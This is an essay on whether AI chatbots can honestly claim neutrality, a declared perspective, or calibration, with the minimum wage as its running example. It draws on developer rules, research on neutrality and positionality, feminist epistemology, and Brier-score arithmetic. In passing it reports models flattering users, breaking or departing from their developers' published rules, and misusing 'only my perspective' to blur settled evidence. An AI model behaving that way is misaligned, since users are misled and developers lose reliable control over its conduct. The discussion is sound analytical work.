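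When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI accepts the reply "I don't have any opinions on that", followed by an offer to present several perspectives. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. If a model consistently favours one side when made to choose, OpenAI's reply is hard to defend, and Anthropic's approach is much closer to what a judge does.

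### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues give moral and practical reasons for wanting neutrality but think complete neutrality is impossible. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that every available answer takes some position. A moderate view is itself a political view, and doing nothing helps whichever side is already ahead. (In the American minimum wage debate, silence helps those who are content with the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour.) Even the commitment to neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. No one could be sure of having achieved neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully observe intentions.

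Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Language models acquire leanings from their training text and raters. Their output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average could still sometimes give a one-sided answer.

Some of these arguments prove less than they seem to. The point about moderates counts against splitting the difference, but not against describing each position. A chatbot that explains why some people want a $17 minimum wage and others want no federal minimum is not recommending a figure in between. The point about randomness is a more serious problem for a neutrality claim, because the claim is about the answer each user sees. Balanced answers to other people don't help a user who gets a one-sided one.

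Fisher and colleagues base their solution on a point made by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz did not think that governments should be neutral about how people ought to live, but his point is useful to anyone who does want neutrality, because imperfect neutrality can still be good enough. Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality in a single answer, in a whole system, or in the "ecosystem" of all the AI models in use. They rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's freedom to get the information they want. The table applies the techniques to the minimum-wage question.

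| Level | Technique | What happens when someone asks about the minimum wage | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the year of the last federal increase | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
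| Answer | Output transparency | It argues for an increase and labels the answer as leaning left | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives a waiter and a restaurant owner much the same answer | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Progressives get a progressive model and conservatives a conservative one | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes a description of the model's overall lean | Safety, fairness |
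| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among chatbots that lean in different directions | Safety, clarity |

Several of these would surprise someone who asked for a neutral chatbot. Under the two kinds of transparency, the model discloses its lean and labels it, so they support a perspectival claim. Reflective neutrality gives people a model that agrees with them, which OpenAI's 2026 rule forbids unless they explicitly ask for it. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M gives about the same answer to question x whether its background information is K or L. This prevents a model from treating users differently but still lets it favour one side of a dispute, so a chatbot that told everyone the minimum wage should be raised would satisfy the definition.

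Avoidance also risks seeming to take a side. Fisher and colleagues point out that a bare statement of current school spending may sound like approval of it. A chatbot that answers the wage question with "The federal minimum is $7.25" may likewise sound as if it approves of that wage.

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague on purpose. But a chatbot answering a question about the minimum wage has to decide whether to include proposals such as abolishing it or setting it at $30. Each added view makes the answer longer and harder to use. Giving a poorly supported view as much space as a well-supported one also misleads people about the evidence, a problem Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism".

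Degrees of neutrality also need a scale, but neutrality, unlike flatness, doesn't have one that everybody accepts. If a chatbot gives three arguments against a higher minimum wage and two for it, then adds a third in favor, a supporter may think the answer has become more neutral. An opponent may think it was more neutral before, because lost jobs deserve more space than lower staff turnover. Both accept that neutrality comes in degrees, but they would rank the two answers in opposite orders.

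### Letting experts set the scale

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, let experts choose the scale. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company interviewed senior practitioners and turned their reasoning into written standards. Its experts on news and politics come from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia. For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that sorts prompts by type before anyone judges the reply, because what counts as balanced depends on what the user asked.

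A model asked for a speech in favour of a $17 minimum wage passes if it writes a one-sided speech and fails if it refuses. If the user asks why greedy employers oppose fair pay, the model should correct the loaded premise without overcorrecting. A plain "should" question calls for a balanced presentation that doesn't steer the user. A model may call an issue nuanced only if its answer shows real complexity, since the word can disguise a one-sided reply. The experts also look for false equivalence between strong and weak evidence, and for uneven attribution of claims, which a critic might find in OpenAI's tax answer.

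The definitions of neutrality contradict one another on refusal. Fisher and colleagues list refusal as a way to approximate neutrality, while OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" and Forum AI fails a model that refuses to argue a side on request. Jillian Fisher co-wrote both the Forum AI paper and the earlier one, so this is not simply a disagreement between rival groups.

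To find out whether people could apply the standards consistently, Forum AI had two experts independently judge about 160 prompts and replies. Their agreement on whether a reply was neutral came to 0.72 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Forum AI had set 0.67 as the minimum. The sample was small enough that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.60 and 0.83. On which way the non-neutral replies leaned, agreement was 0.65, just under the minimum, although that task had three categories and was harder. An automated judge then reproduced the experts' final neutrality verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect.)

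These results show that experts can apply the rules fairly consistently and that software can imitate the experts, but not that the rules are correct, because the method defines neutrality by the experts' judgment. The standards closely follow the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organizations, so someone who thinks those organizations are slanted has little reason to accept the standards. Forum AI appointed a bipartisan advisory board partly to address this concern. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and that nobody yet knows whether an equally qualified panel would set different standards.

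### A view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, the media scholar W. Russell Neuman (2026) asks whether a model's mixed human sources, which most of these writers treat as an obstacle to neutrality, could be an advantage. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, religion or talents. His critics doubted that real people could forget who they were. A language model has no income or childhood to forget, but it has learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Neuman suggests that it might approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than removing them as Rawls did, which would give it a "view from everywhere".

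Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists four explanations for a model that sounds impartial:

- It may reason as Rawls hoped people would, protecting basic liberties and the worst off, whoever they happen to be.
- It may be averaging the opinions in its training text.
- It may be repeating the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals and institutions that produce much of that text.
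- Post-training may have rewarded it for talking about fairness, inclusion and safety.

Any of these could produce the same paragraph about the minimum wage, so Neuman proposes varying the question to see how the answers change. Researchers would ask a model to choose a policy first with no assigned identity, then as an employer or a worker, and then without knowing which of the two it will be. They would also replace familiar groups with the invented Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated population, income and health. If the model's choice changes only when the researchers restore the real names, it is reacting to the names. Another test makes a historically dominant group the poorest, and a Rawlsian model should then protect that group. Researchers could also compare a model before and after post-training to distinguish what it absorbed from text and what its developer taught it.

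The abstract promises data comparing people, base models (which have had no post-training) and finished models on classic moral dilemmas. The draft contains no such data and describes the comparisons as research that somebody should do.

Good results would still not make a model neutral about the minimum wage. Rawls would judge an increase mainly by what it does for the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Neuman discusses, showed that someone who had an equal chance of becoming any person and wanted the highest expected welfare would add up everyone's gains and losses. An increase that helps millions of workers a little and puts 0.7 million people out of work might pass Harsanyi's test and fail Rawls's, if the people who lose their jobs are among the worst off. Both tests are impartial between people, since neither depends on who the winners are. But they can lead to different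 policies, so a chatbot that applied either one would be taking a side. It would lack the impartiality between views that the developers promise.

### What happened in newsrooms

American journalists have claimed something like neutrality for about a century. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who had watched reporters at work, called their objectivity a "strategic ritual". Reporters presented conflicting claims, added supporting facts, used quotation marks to distance themselves from what people said, and put the most important facts first. These habits protected them from libel suits and angry critics whether or not the story was fair. Reporters could even get their own opinions into print by quoting someone else who expressed them.

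OpenAI's rule requires much the same habits. The model should give the strongest arguments for each position, rely on reputable sources, and avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone. A chatbot that does all this has a good defence against complaints, but it may still quote the wrong economist.

A ritual can still be useful because its steps are visible. A reader can check whether both sides of the minimum-wage debate were presented, but can't check a writer's private sense of fairness. Forum AI's rules are meant to make more of the steps checkable, including ones that Tuchman's reporters could have used to hide an opinion.

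The press critic Jay Rosen uses Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" to criticize journalists who place themselves midway between two parties. He thinks they ask for trust on the grounds that they have no view of their own, and that this gives them an excuse not to find out who is right. He would prefer them to explain their perspective and show their evidence. Defenders of neutral chatbots can reply that both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to state well-supported facts plainly, so the written rules don't excuse that kind of evasion. Rosen's point about trust is harder to dismiss, because if people discover a lean in a source that claimed to have none, they have reason to doubt whatever else it told them about itself.

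Vauhini Vara's *Atlantic* article of December 2025, which the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science announced under the title *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, added an objection specific to AI companies. A chatbot whose maker promises objectivity can still be optimistic about technology in a way that suits its maker. The Model Spec contains some of this optimism. In its commentary, OpenAI says it expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society", comparable to basic internet infrastructure, but whether people should welcome that is contested.

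OpenAI has a partial answer. Its rules require the model to write a critique of the company's decision not to release all its models openly if a user asks for one. But that user already knows there is a dispute. A town councillor who asks how to improve the local schools may get an answer that assumes more software would help, and both the councillor and the developer may not realize the topic is controversial. The balancing rule covers "topics with multiple perspectives", so it works only when a person or the model notices that a topic has them.

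### Aiming at neutrality and claiming it

The arguments from scale, autonomy and professional reticence are reasons for a developer to try to make its chatbot neutral, but they don't show that it has succeeded, which a claim of neutrality requires. OpenAI states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, with the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. That figure isn't specific to neutrality, but it shows how far a model's behavior can depart from its developer's published rules.

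A model can easily avoid overclaiming by describing what it tried to do instead of what it achieved. "I have tried to include the main arguments on both sides" is still true if the attempt fails, unlike "This answer favours neither side." But many readers will take the first sentence to mean the second, especially if they aren't told how often such attempts fail.

To justify the second sentence, a developer would have to specify in advance what it means by neutral, so that it can't choose whichever definition its model already meets. Governments have begun to write definitions, and researchers have proposed others. Under one of these, maximum equal approval, the neutral answer is the one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible.

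Testers would then need to examine the answers people actually get. Using the finished product, with its memory and system prompt, they would ask about the minimum wage many times, sometimes as a union organizer would and sometimes as a restaurant owner would. They would request a speech for each side and compare the quality. They would also have to look for missing arguments, which is probably the hardest part because there is nothing in the text to point to. Some of the questions should be ones that don't look political, like the councillor's.

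People outside the company should do the judging because companies, as Goldfarb and colleagues put it, "cannot credibly grade their own homework". The judges should include experts and people who hold the opposing views, and they would have to repeat the tests when the model changes.

Neutrality comes in degrees, so the result would be a measurement. A good result might justify the claim that reviewers from both parties found 4% of a model's answers on American economic policy one-sided, and that the one-sided answers leaned left about as often as right. (The numbers are invented.) This would be evidence of neutrality on economic policy, but not on immigration or on whether a town should buy more software.

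## The case for declaring a perspective

Reviewers from opposing parties will notice each other's assumptions but can easily miss the ones they share. If Republicans and Democrats both take economic growth to be the main sign of a healthy economy, neither group will object when a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage is based on that view. The answer can pass a bipartisan test of neutrality and still reflect a particular perspective.

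Some philosophers of science noticed this weakness in research decades ago. They wanted investigators to examine their own perspective and let others criticize it. Their work is the background to the perspectival claim, in which a model or its developer states the perspective behind an answer.

### Objectivity without the god trick

Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, wrote that feminist critics of science, including herself, were tempted by two positions. The first was to treat every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power. This view made hostile research easy to attack, but it left the critics unable to say that their own accounts were any truer. Haraway also complained that it gave them "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". The second was to insist on a feminist version of objectivity. She wanted to admit that all knowledge has a history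 and also keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

Haraway criticizes what she calls the god trick, "seeing everything from nowhere". All seeing happens from some place and through some eye or instrument. A dog sees little colour but has a powerful sense of smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a space probe sends back signals that someone has to turn into pictures. Each picks out some things and misses others. If an observer says where she stood and what she looked through, other people can work out what she could not have seen. They can't check this if she claims to have stood nowhere, and Haraway calls such claims literally irresponsible because nobody can hold the speaker to account for them.

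She criticizes relativism, the view that all positions are equally good, just as strongly, describing it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". A chatbot can do this too if it lists what supporters and opponents of a $17 minimum wage say and stops at "it depends on your values". It has still chosen which arguments to list, without telling the reader how. Haraway also denies that adding partial views together produces a complete one, which counts against Neuman's hope that a language model might reach a "view from everywhere".

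### Partial views and better ones

Someone can accept that every view is partial and still deny that any position is better than the rest. Standpoint theory adds the more controversial claim that people in some social positions notice things that others miss.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Sandra Harding (1993) traces this idea to Hegel's reflections on what a slave's life reveals about the relation between master and slave. Marx and his followers made a similar argument about industrial workers, and feminists adapted it in the 1970s. Harding's main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the cleaning and caring for other people, which freed men in the ruling groups to concentrate on abstract work. The better the women did it, the less those men noticed that it was work. Someone who starts from the women's day will ask why this work falls to one group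 and what that does to the economy, which someone who starts from the men's day may never think to ask.

Harding argues that research should take its problems, but not its solutions, from marginalized lives, and that starting there does not guarantee a good result. She says people in dominant groups can start there too, as Hegel did when he analyzed the relation between master and slave from the slave's position. Haraway adds that the views of the less powerful need criticism like any others, and that learning to see from their position takes a lot of skill.

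An economist with payroll data will naturally ask how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. A researcher who started from a waiter's working week might ask whether shifts become shorter or less predictable, which a count of jobs would miss, even if the answer is in the employer's records. But a cook who lost her job after the increase is also disadvantaged, and a researcher who started from her life might ask different questions. Harding expects such conflicts and wants research to start from many kinds of lives. Standpoint theory can therefore improve the questions people ask about the minimum wage, but it doesn't settle whether to raise it.

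Harding argues that the usual ideal of objectivity is too weak to catch the values that scientists all share. When different scientists repeat an experiment, the values on which they differ tend to stand out against results that stay the same. The values they share go unnoticed and may also have shaped the choice of problem and the wording of the hypothesis before anyone tested it. Harding's alternative, which she calls strong objectivity, requires scientists to study themselves and their communities as critically as they study everything else, from the perspective of people whom those communities have pushed aside.

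Some feminists wanted to drop the word "objectivity", but Harding kept it. She argues that people need it to distinguish how a group wants the world to be from how it is, and that feminists need it for their own disagreements. She also rejects the idea that a claim and its denial can be equally true. One of her examples is the theory that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they take maths courses. Her most disputable claim is that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. A reader could reject this generalization about the history of research and still accept most of strong objectivity.

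### Who checks the assumptions?

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Helen Longino explains how values get into careful research. Data alone do not determine which hypothesis to accept. Suppose people with more of a certain hormone behave differently. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones regulate such behaviour and are not just a by-product of it. Researchers usually leave such assumptions unstated, and social values can enter through them. The analysis that measured employment as a share of state population relied on a less political assumption, that a minimum-wage increase leaves the population unchanged.

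No individual can be sure of noticing every assumption, so Longino treats objectivity as something a community achieves through criticism. She gives four conditions for the criticism to be effective:

- The community has recognized places for criticism.
- People respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds.
- There are public standards for critics to appeal to, and critics can challenge the standards as well.
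- Members have a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that status alone does not settle an argument.

A community can meet all four of Longino's conditions and still entrench an assumption that every member shares. Her solution is openness to criticism from outside. If an outsider shows that the assumption lacks firm support, the community may keep it but must admit the lack of support and become less confident in it.

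Harding classes Longino as a feminist empiricist and contrasts that approach with her own, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* describes the main feminist approaches as having converged over time. Haraway, Harding and Longino all want to keep objectivity and make it more demanding.

Private conversations with a chatbot meet Longino's conditions poorly. If a million people ask about the minimum wage in separate chats, none of them sees anyone else's objection. A user who complains may get a better answer, but the next user will probably get the original one. Published rules such as OpenAI's supply a public standard, and a declared perspective would help further by giving outsiders something definite to criticize. On Longino's account, though, the declaration alone would not make the answer objective, because somebody would still have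 to criticize it and somebody else would have to respond.

### Biased compared with what?

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what language models do, because bias is a departure from a standard. When a bank uses software to decide on loans, discrimination law supplies the standard, and an auditor can change the applicant's sex on the form and see whether the decision changes. When a chatbot discusses the minimum wage, there is no decision to audit, and no law specifies the right answer. Even specialists often leave the standard unstated. The paper cites a review of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

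They prefer the term positionality, which means both the position from which a person or system speaks and the practice of stating it. Social scientists already publish positionality statements describing their relation to their subject and the people they study. Calling an answer biased suggests that an unbiased answer exists and that correcting the bias would produce it. One of their examples is a policy that people must use their real names. Asking whether the policy is biased leaves out the questions of what a real name is and who gets to decide, and every such policy depends on an answer to both.

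Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, runs into a similar difficulty with a mathematical definition. Resnik first defines bias as the extent to which a system's output ignores its input:

B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o))

P(o) is the probability of each output o before the system takes the input into account. P(o|a) is its probability given the input a, and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If a chatbot recommended a higher minimum wage no matter what anyone asked, D would be zero and its bias would be infinite. But every useful system has some prior inclinations, so bias in this sense need not be harmful. To define harmful bias, Resnik has to add the idea of information that a system ought not to use, and the mathematics does not determine which information that is.

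Resnik gives three statistically true statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It would be wrong to use the third to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. The patterns in training text do not mark which of them are acceptable to rely on. People who agree about the nurses may still disagree about what a model should use when answering a question about the minimum wage. Suppose the user mentions owning a restaurant. A model that ignores this is more biased by Resnik's formula, but a model that tilts its answer to suit the owner breaks OpenAI's rule.

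However, Murray-Rust and colleagues overstate the contrast between the two words. Testers can supply a standard for conversations, for example by asking for a speech on each side and comparing their quality. They do show that someone has to choose the standard and defend the choice. Positionality needs reference points too, since "left of centre" means nothing until someone says where the centre is. Its advantage is that people can use it to describe an answer's position without implying that only one position is correct.

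### From training text to conversation

A model's position builds up in layers, and each layer inherits something from the ones below. At every layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position the makers hold, the position they intend the system to have, and the position the system enacts through its behavior. The table gives examples.

| Layer | Makers | What they intend | What can happen instead |
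|---|---|---|---|
| The world's texts | Authors, most of whom never thought about language models | Whatever each author wanted to say | A model repeats satire as fact |
| Training text | People who collect and filter the text | To leave out harmful material | One filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text |
| Post-training | Raters, safety teams and people who write the rules | Behaviour that fits a published constitution or specification | The model flatters users or breaks the rules |
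| System prompt | Product teams and business customers | A particular identity, set of values and style | The model's earlier position persists underneath |
| Application | Interface designers and people who choose the search sources | A product that users find helpful and clear | Confident presentation makes people rely on an answer whether or not it is accurate |
| Conversation | The user | A requested stance or role | The model drifts away from it |

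The position a model enacts in its answers can differ from its makers' position. A company whose employees all voted Republican could release a chatbot that leans left, because the employees wrote almost none of the training text. Someone deciding how to take an answer mainly needs to know the position the model enacts. Information about the makers and their intentions helps explain that position and identify who could change it.

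Murray-Rust and colleagues also noticed that some positions get more attention than others. Researchers study the demographics of raters, and scholars disclose their own use of AI, but AI companies mostly describe themselves in terms of general values. Third parties provide most of the evidence about the positions that products show in practice. Companies seldom publish an account of a finished product's position that covers the combined effect of all the layers.

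A few projects say where their training text comes from and whose viewpoint it reflects. Te Hiku Media makes Māori language models from text that the Māori community governs, and the Dutch project GPT-NL presents its data as having a European viewpoint. Most large models come with no such description. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply to Neuman that a model's supposed view from everywhere is a particular viewpoint whose origin has been forgotten.

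In 2025 Ludovico Conti and Peter Seele proposed that AI systems should come with positionality statements. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarize the proposal, programmers would set out their assumptions and political biases, and users would then receive a statement of the "residual and inherited biases that may skew algorithmic outputs". These statements would be useful, but they would depend partly on what programmers can recognize about themselves, and assumptions shared by a whole team are the hardest to recognize.

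Developers often treat the people who label and rate examples as interchangeable. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues invited crowd workers to reflect on how their own position affects their judgments. With information like this, a developer might discover that raters who had worked for tips and raters who had not preferred different answers about the minimum wage, and could disclose that difference.

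### What Anthropic tried in 2024

Anthropic came close to the perspectival claim in *Claude's Character* (2024), two years before these arguments about positionality appeared. In it, the company explained how it had shaped the personality of its Claude 3 models. It considered three ways for Claude to handle questions of politics and values, and rejected all of them.

Claude could have adopted the views of whoever it was talking to, which Anthropic called "pandering and insincere". It could have held middle views, such as political centrism or a blend of moral theories, but that would still have required accepting a single political and moral outlook. Or it could have claimed to have no opinions. Anthropic objected that models pick up leanings during training, some by accident, so training a model to deny having opinions makes it seem more objective than it is. This objection applies directly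 to "I don't have any opinions on that", a reply that OpenAI accepts.

Anthropic decided that it could train models to be open-minded but honest about whatever views they leaned towards after training, even when the user disagreed. It wanted people to know that they were not dealing with "an objective and infallible source of truth". Researchers wrote a list of traits, including a willingness to disagree with views that Claude considers unethical, extreme or mistaken. Claude then wrote messages that a user might send, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train the model. No human raters took part, though researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

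The company mostly preferred broad traits to specific opinions. In the post, it said that Claude had a perspective but did not say what Claude's leanings were.

Later guidance called for more reticence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic released a method for checking Claude's even-handedness and said Claude should avoid coming across as conservative or liberal. To do this, the company used system prompts and rewarded neutral answers in training. The Decoder interpreted this as Anthropic adapting to political demands in the United States.

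In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic adopted a reticence rule and largely gave up on having Claude state its opinions, but it still objected to Claude claiming to have none. The old and new policies are closer than they look, because a model can be honest about a lean when someone asks without announcing it to everyone.

### A statement for the minimum-wage answer

The following statement could accompany a chatbot's answer of "Yes, I think so" when asked whether the minimum wage should be raised. Its test results and complaints procedure are fictional.

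> On questions about pay, I tend to put the incomes of low-paid workers ahead of profits and prices. My developer did not intend this. Outside testers asked me 200 questions about pay, each in several wordings, and I favoured the higher-pay option about 70% of the time. I learned mostly from English text by people with office jobs, and from very little text by people who lost work after a wage increase. If you care more than I do about people who lose work, or about small businesses, you could accept the same estimates and oppose the increase. If an answer does not fit this description, you can report it to my developer, which publishes the reports and its replies.

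A restaurant owner could ask for the answer again with the priorities reversed and see which sentences changed. After reading the sentence about training text, a reader might look for interviews with people who lost their jobs. A sceptical reader could also test the statement on other questions about pay.

The statement would help less in judging a particular answer, which might be one of the 30% that didn't favour higher pay. Unlike the yellow edge in Funke's drawings, the lean is also hard to correct for, because readers can't tell from "I tend to put the incomes of low-paid workers first" which study the model left out. Even the 70% depends on which answers the testers counted as favouring higher pay.

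The statement is also longer than the reply it describes, so a chatbot would probably have to put one sentence in the answer and the rest behind a link that few people open. Only experiments can show whether readers would do anything useful with either part.

### Can a program have a position?

A researcher's positionality statement usually describes the researcher's life. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a language model has no life experience to describe, but they argue that people treat its output as if someone were speaking, and often give it more credit than it deserves. They conclude that it is reasonable to ask where the output comes from without deciding whether the model is really a speaker. Haraway's theory supports them, because she applied it to cameras and scanners and wrote that the embodiment she had in mind need not be organic.

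A model cannot be held accountable for what it says. A researcher who declares a position can lose an argument or a reputation over it. A model has no reputation of its own, so its declaration carries weight only if the developer takes responsibility for it.

There is also an ethical objection. Standpoint theory gave people whom others refused to believe, such as Black women, a way to defend what they knew, so applying it to the products of large companies may look like a misuse. Murray-Rust and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they are using the theory for the opposite purpose, to criticize the excessive credibility people give chatbots.

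This is a good answer on the point that every view is partial, but it doesn't entitle a chatbot to claim that its position reveals more than others do. A model that announced it was speaking from the standpoint of low-paid workers would be appropriating the vision of less powerful people while claiming to see from their position, which Haraway warned against. Developers could involve those people instead. *The violence of the majority* calls for including under-represented perspectives at every stage, from data collection to deployment.

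### Rituals and excuses

Academics disagree about whether positionality statements are useful. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that they make researchers think about whose perspectives their choices leave out, even in studies that use surveys or administrative data. *Positionality and Its Problems* recommends avoiding them, arguing that no one can write a credible one because the writer's position constrains the statement as well as the research. Haraway noted the same difficulty, writing that "we are not immediately present to ourselves".

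This problem is easier to deal with for language models. Outsiders can test a model in a way they can't test a sociologist, by asking it thousands of questions and varying one detail at a time. They can then write the statement of its perspective from the results.

Statements of perspective can also become a habit that changes nothing. Alejandro, in *Reflexivity in practice*, warns that researchers' reflections on their own position, if nobody evaluates them, can become token acknowledgements that only look like self-examination. *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections*, an early comparison of ChatGPT with a human researcher, similarly found that ChatGPT stressed its limitations at analysing qualitative data, but the themes it identified showed no sign of them.

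Alejandro recommends checking whether researchers reflected properly and whether the reflection improved the study. A developer could likewise compare a chatbot's answers before and after an investigation of its position. If the chatbot still leaves out the same arguments about the minimum wage, the investigation has added little beyond a disclaimer.

A model can also use "that is only my perspective" as an excuse. If it said this after telling a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, it would make settled evidence sound like a matter of opinion. Harding's argument against relativism rules this out. A model can reasonably declare a perspective on whose losses count for more, or on an assumption that researchers still dispute, but it can't defend a misquoted estimate as a matter of perspective.

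### Shifting positions and divided publics

Some models may not have a position stable enough to declare. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in answers to a political questionnaire. If framing matters nearly as much in ordinary conversations, a declaration such as "I put the incomes of low-paid workers first" describes only a small part of the answers users will get.

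If a model's answers vary, its developer could describe how they vary. "I tend to agree with the politics a user has mentioned" would be embarrassing to publish but, if true, more useful than a party label. If no one can find a pattern, the developer can report only that the answers are inconsistent.

Companies might also declare a perspective to sell chatbots, competing to offer each political group one that agrees with it. People who already get their news from different places would then get their explanations of economics and medicine from different places too. Gab's Arya suggests that some companies are willing to try this. Longino's account helps show the danger, because each group would check its assumptions against a source that shared them.

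Defenders of disclosure can reply that declaring a lean is different from cultivating one. A developer can report that its chatbot leans left on wages, which would be true whether or not anyone mentioned it, and keep working to reduce the lean. This is a fair defence of a company that discloses an unwanted lean, but the commercial incentive remains, because the company has less reason to correct the lean once it has regular customers who like it. Requiring every chatbot to make the best case for the opposing view on request would reduce the risk, although people who are happy with their answer may never ask.

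### What a developer would have to show

To justify a perspectival claim, a developer would need evidence that the model has a position. Testers would have to find that its answers stayed consistent when they changed the question's wording, the day and the user's apparent politics, or varied as the developer's statement described. As with a neutrality claim, they would have to test the finished product.

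The statement should also be specific enough that it could be proved wrong. One test would be to show it to people who had never used the chatbot and ask them to predict its answers to new questions, such as whether cities should cap rents. A comparison group would do the same task without seeing the statement. If both groups did equally well, the statement would be uninformative, however candid it sounded. Anthropic's 2024 post could not have passed this test, because it named none of Claude's leanings.

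The developer would need a wider range of critics to find assumptions that both parties share. It could recruit people who rarely appear in its training text or among its raters, including some who lost jobs after a wage increase, and ask them what the answers left out. It would then have to publish their criticisms and say what it changed, or why it changed nothing.

If all this went well, a model could honestly say that it puts the incomes of low-paid workers first when it answers questions about pay. That statement would not settle whether this is the right priority, or whether the model is right about how many jobs a $17 minimum wage would eliminate.

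## The case for claiming calibration

Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage may never agree on whether a chatbot's answer was fair, but they can agree on how many of its predictions came true. The calibration claim rests on that kind of count. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance, and people can rely on her forecasts without knowing how she votes. Similarly, a model can claim calibration whether or not it has a view on the question, and it doesn't have to describe any view it has.

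Readers can also correct for a chatbot's scored record more easily than for a lean it declares. If they learn that only 70% of its "90%" claims come true, they can treat its next "90%" claim as 70% likely.

### The arithmetic of a track record

A model is calibrated if, among all the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p prove true:

P(claim is true | stated confidence is p) = p, for every p the model uses

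Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual definition of calibration for classifiers. Among all cases where a classifier's top choice has confidence c, that choice should be correct a fraction c of the time.

If a model makes 100 claims with 70% confidence and 55 turn out to be true, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated model would do this badly only about once in a thousand tries, provided the claims are independent. With only ten claims, a calibrated model would get five or fewer right about 15% of the time, so a short record is weak evidence about calibration.

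The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to claim i, and xᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of the 55 true claims and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the 45 false ones, for an average of 0.27. A model that said 50% every time, favouring neither outcome, would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

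The score combines several things. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

To use these formulas, testers first group the claims by stated confidence. Group k contains nₖ claims with confidence pₖ, of which a share oₖ prove true, and ō is the share of all claims that prove true. Reliability measures the gap between stated confidence and results, so despite its name, lower is better and zero is best. Resolution measures how well the model separates likely claims from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

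The split works because the average squared error within a group is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The first term is the calibration gap, and the second is the unpredictability left within the group, which shrinks as the model gets better at sorting claims.

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, which averages the plain gap instead of its square:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − pₖ|

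The table compares the overconfident model with two others that judge the same 100 claims. Uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for all three.

| What the model says | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 55% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 are true | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.125 | 0 |

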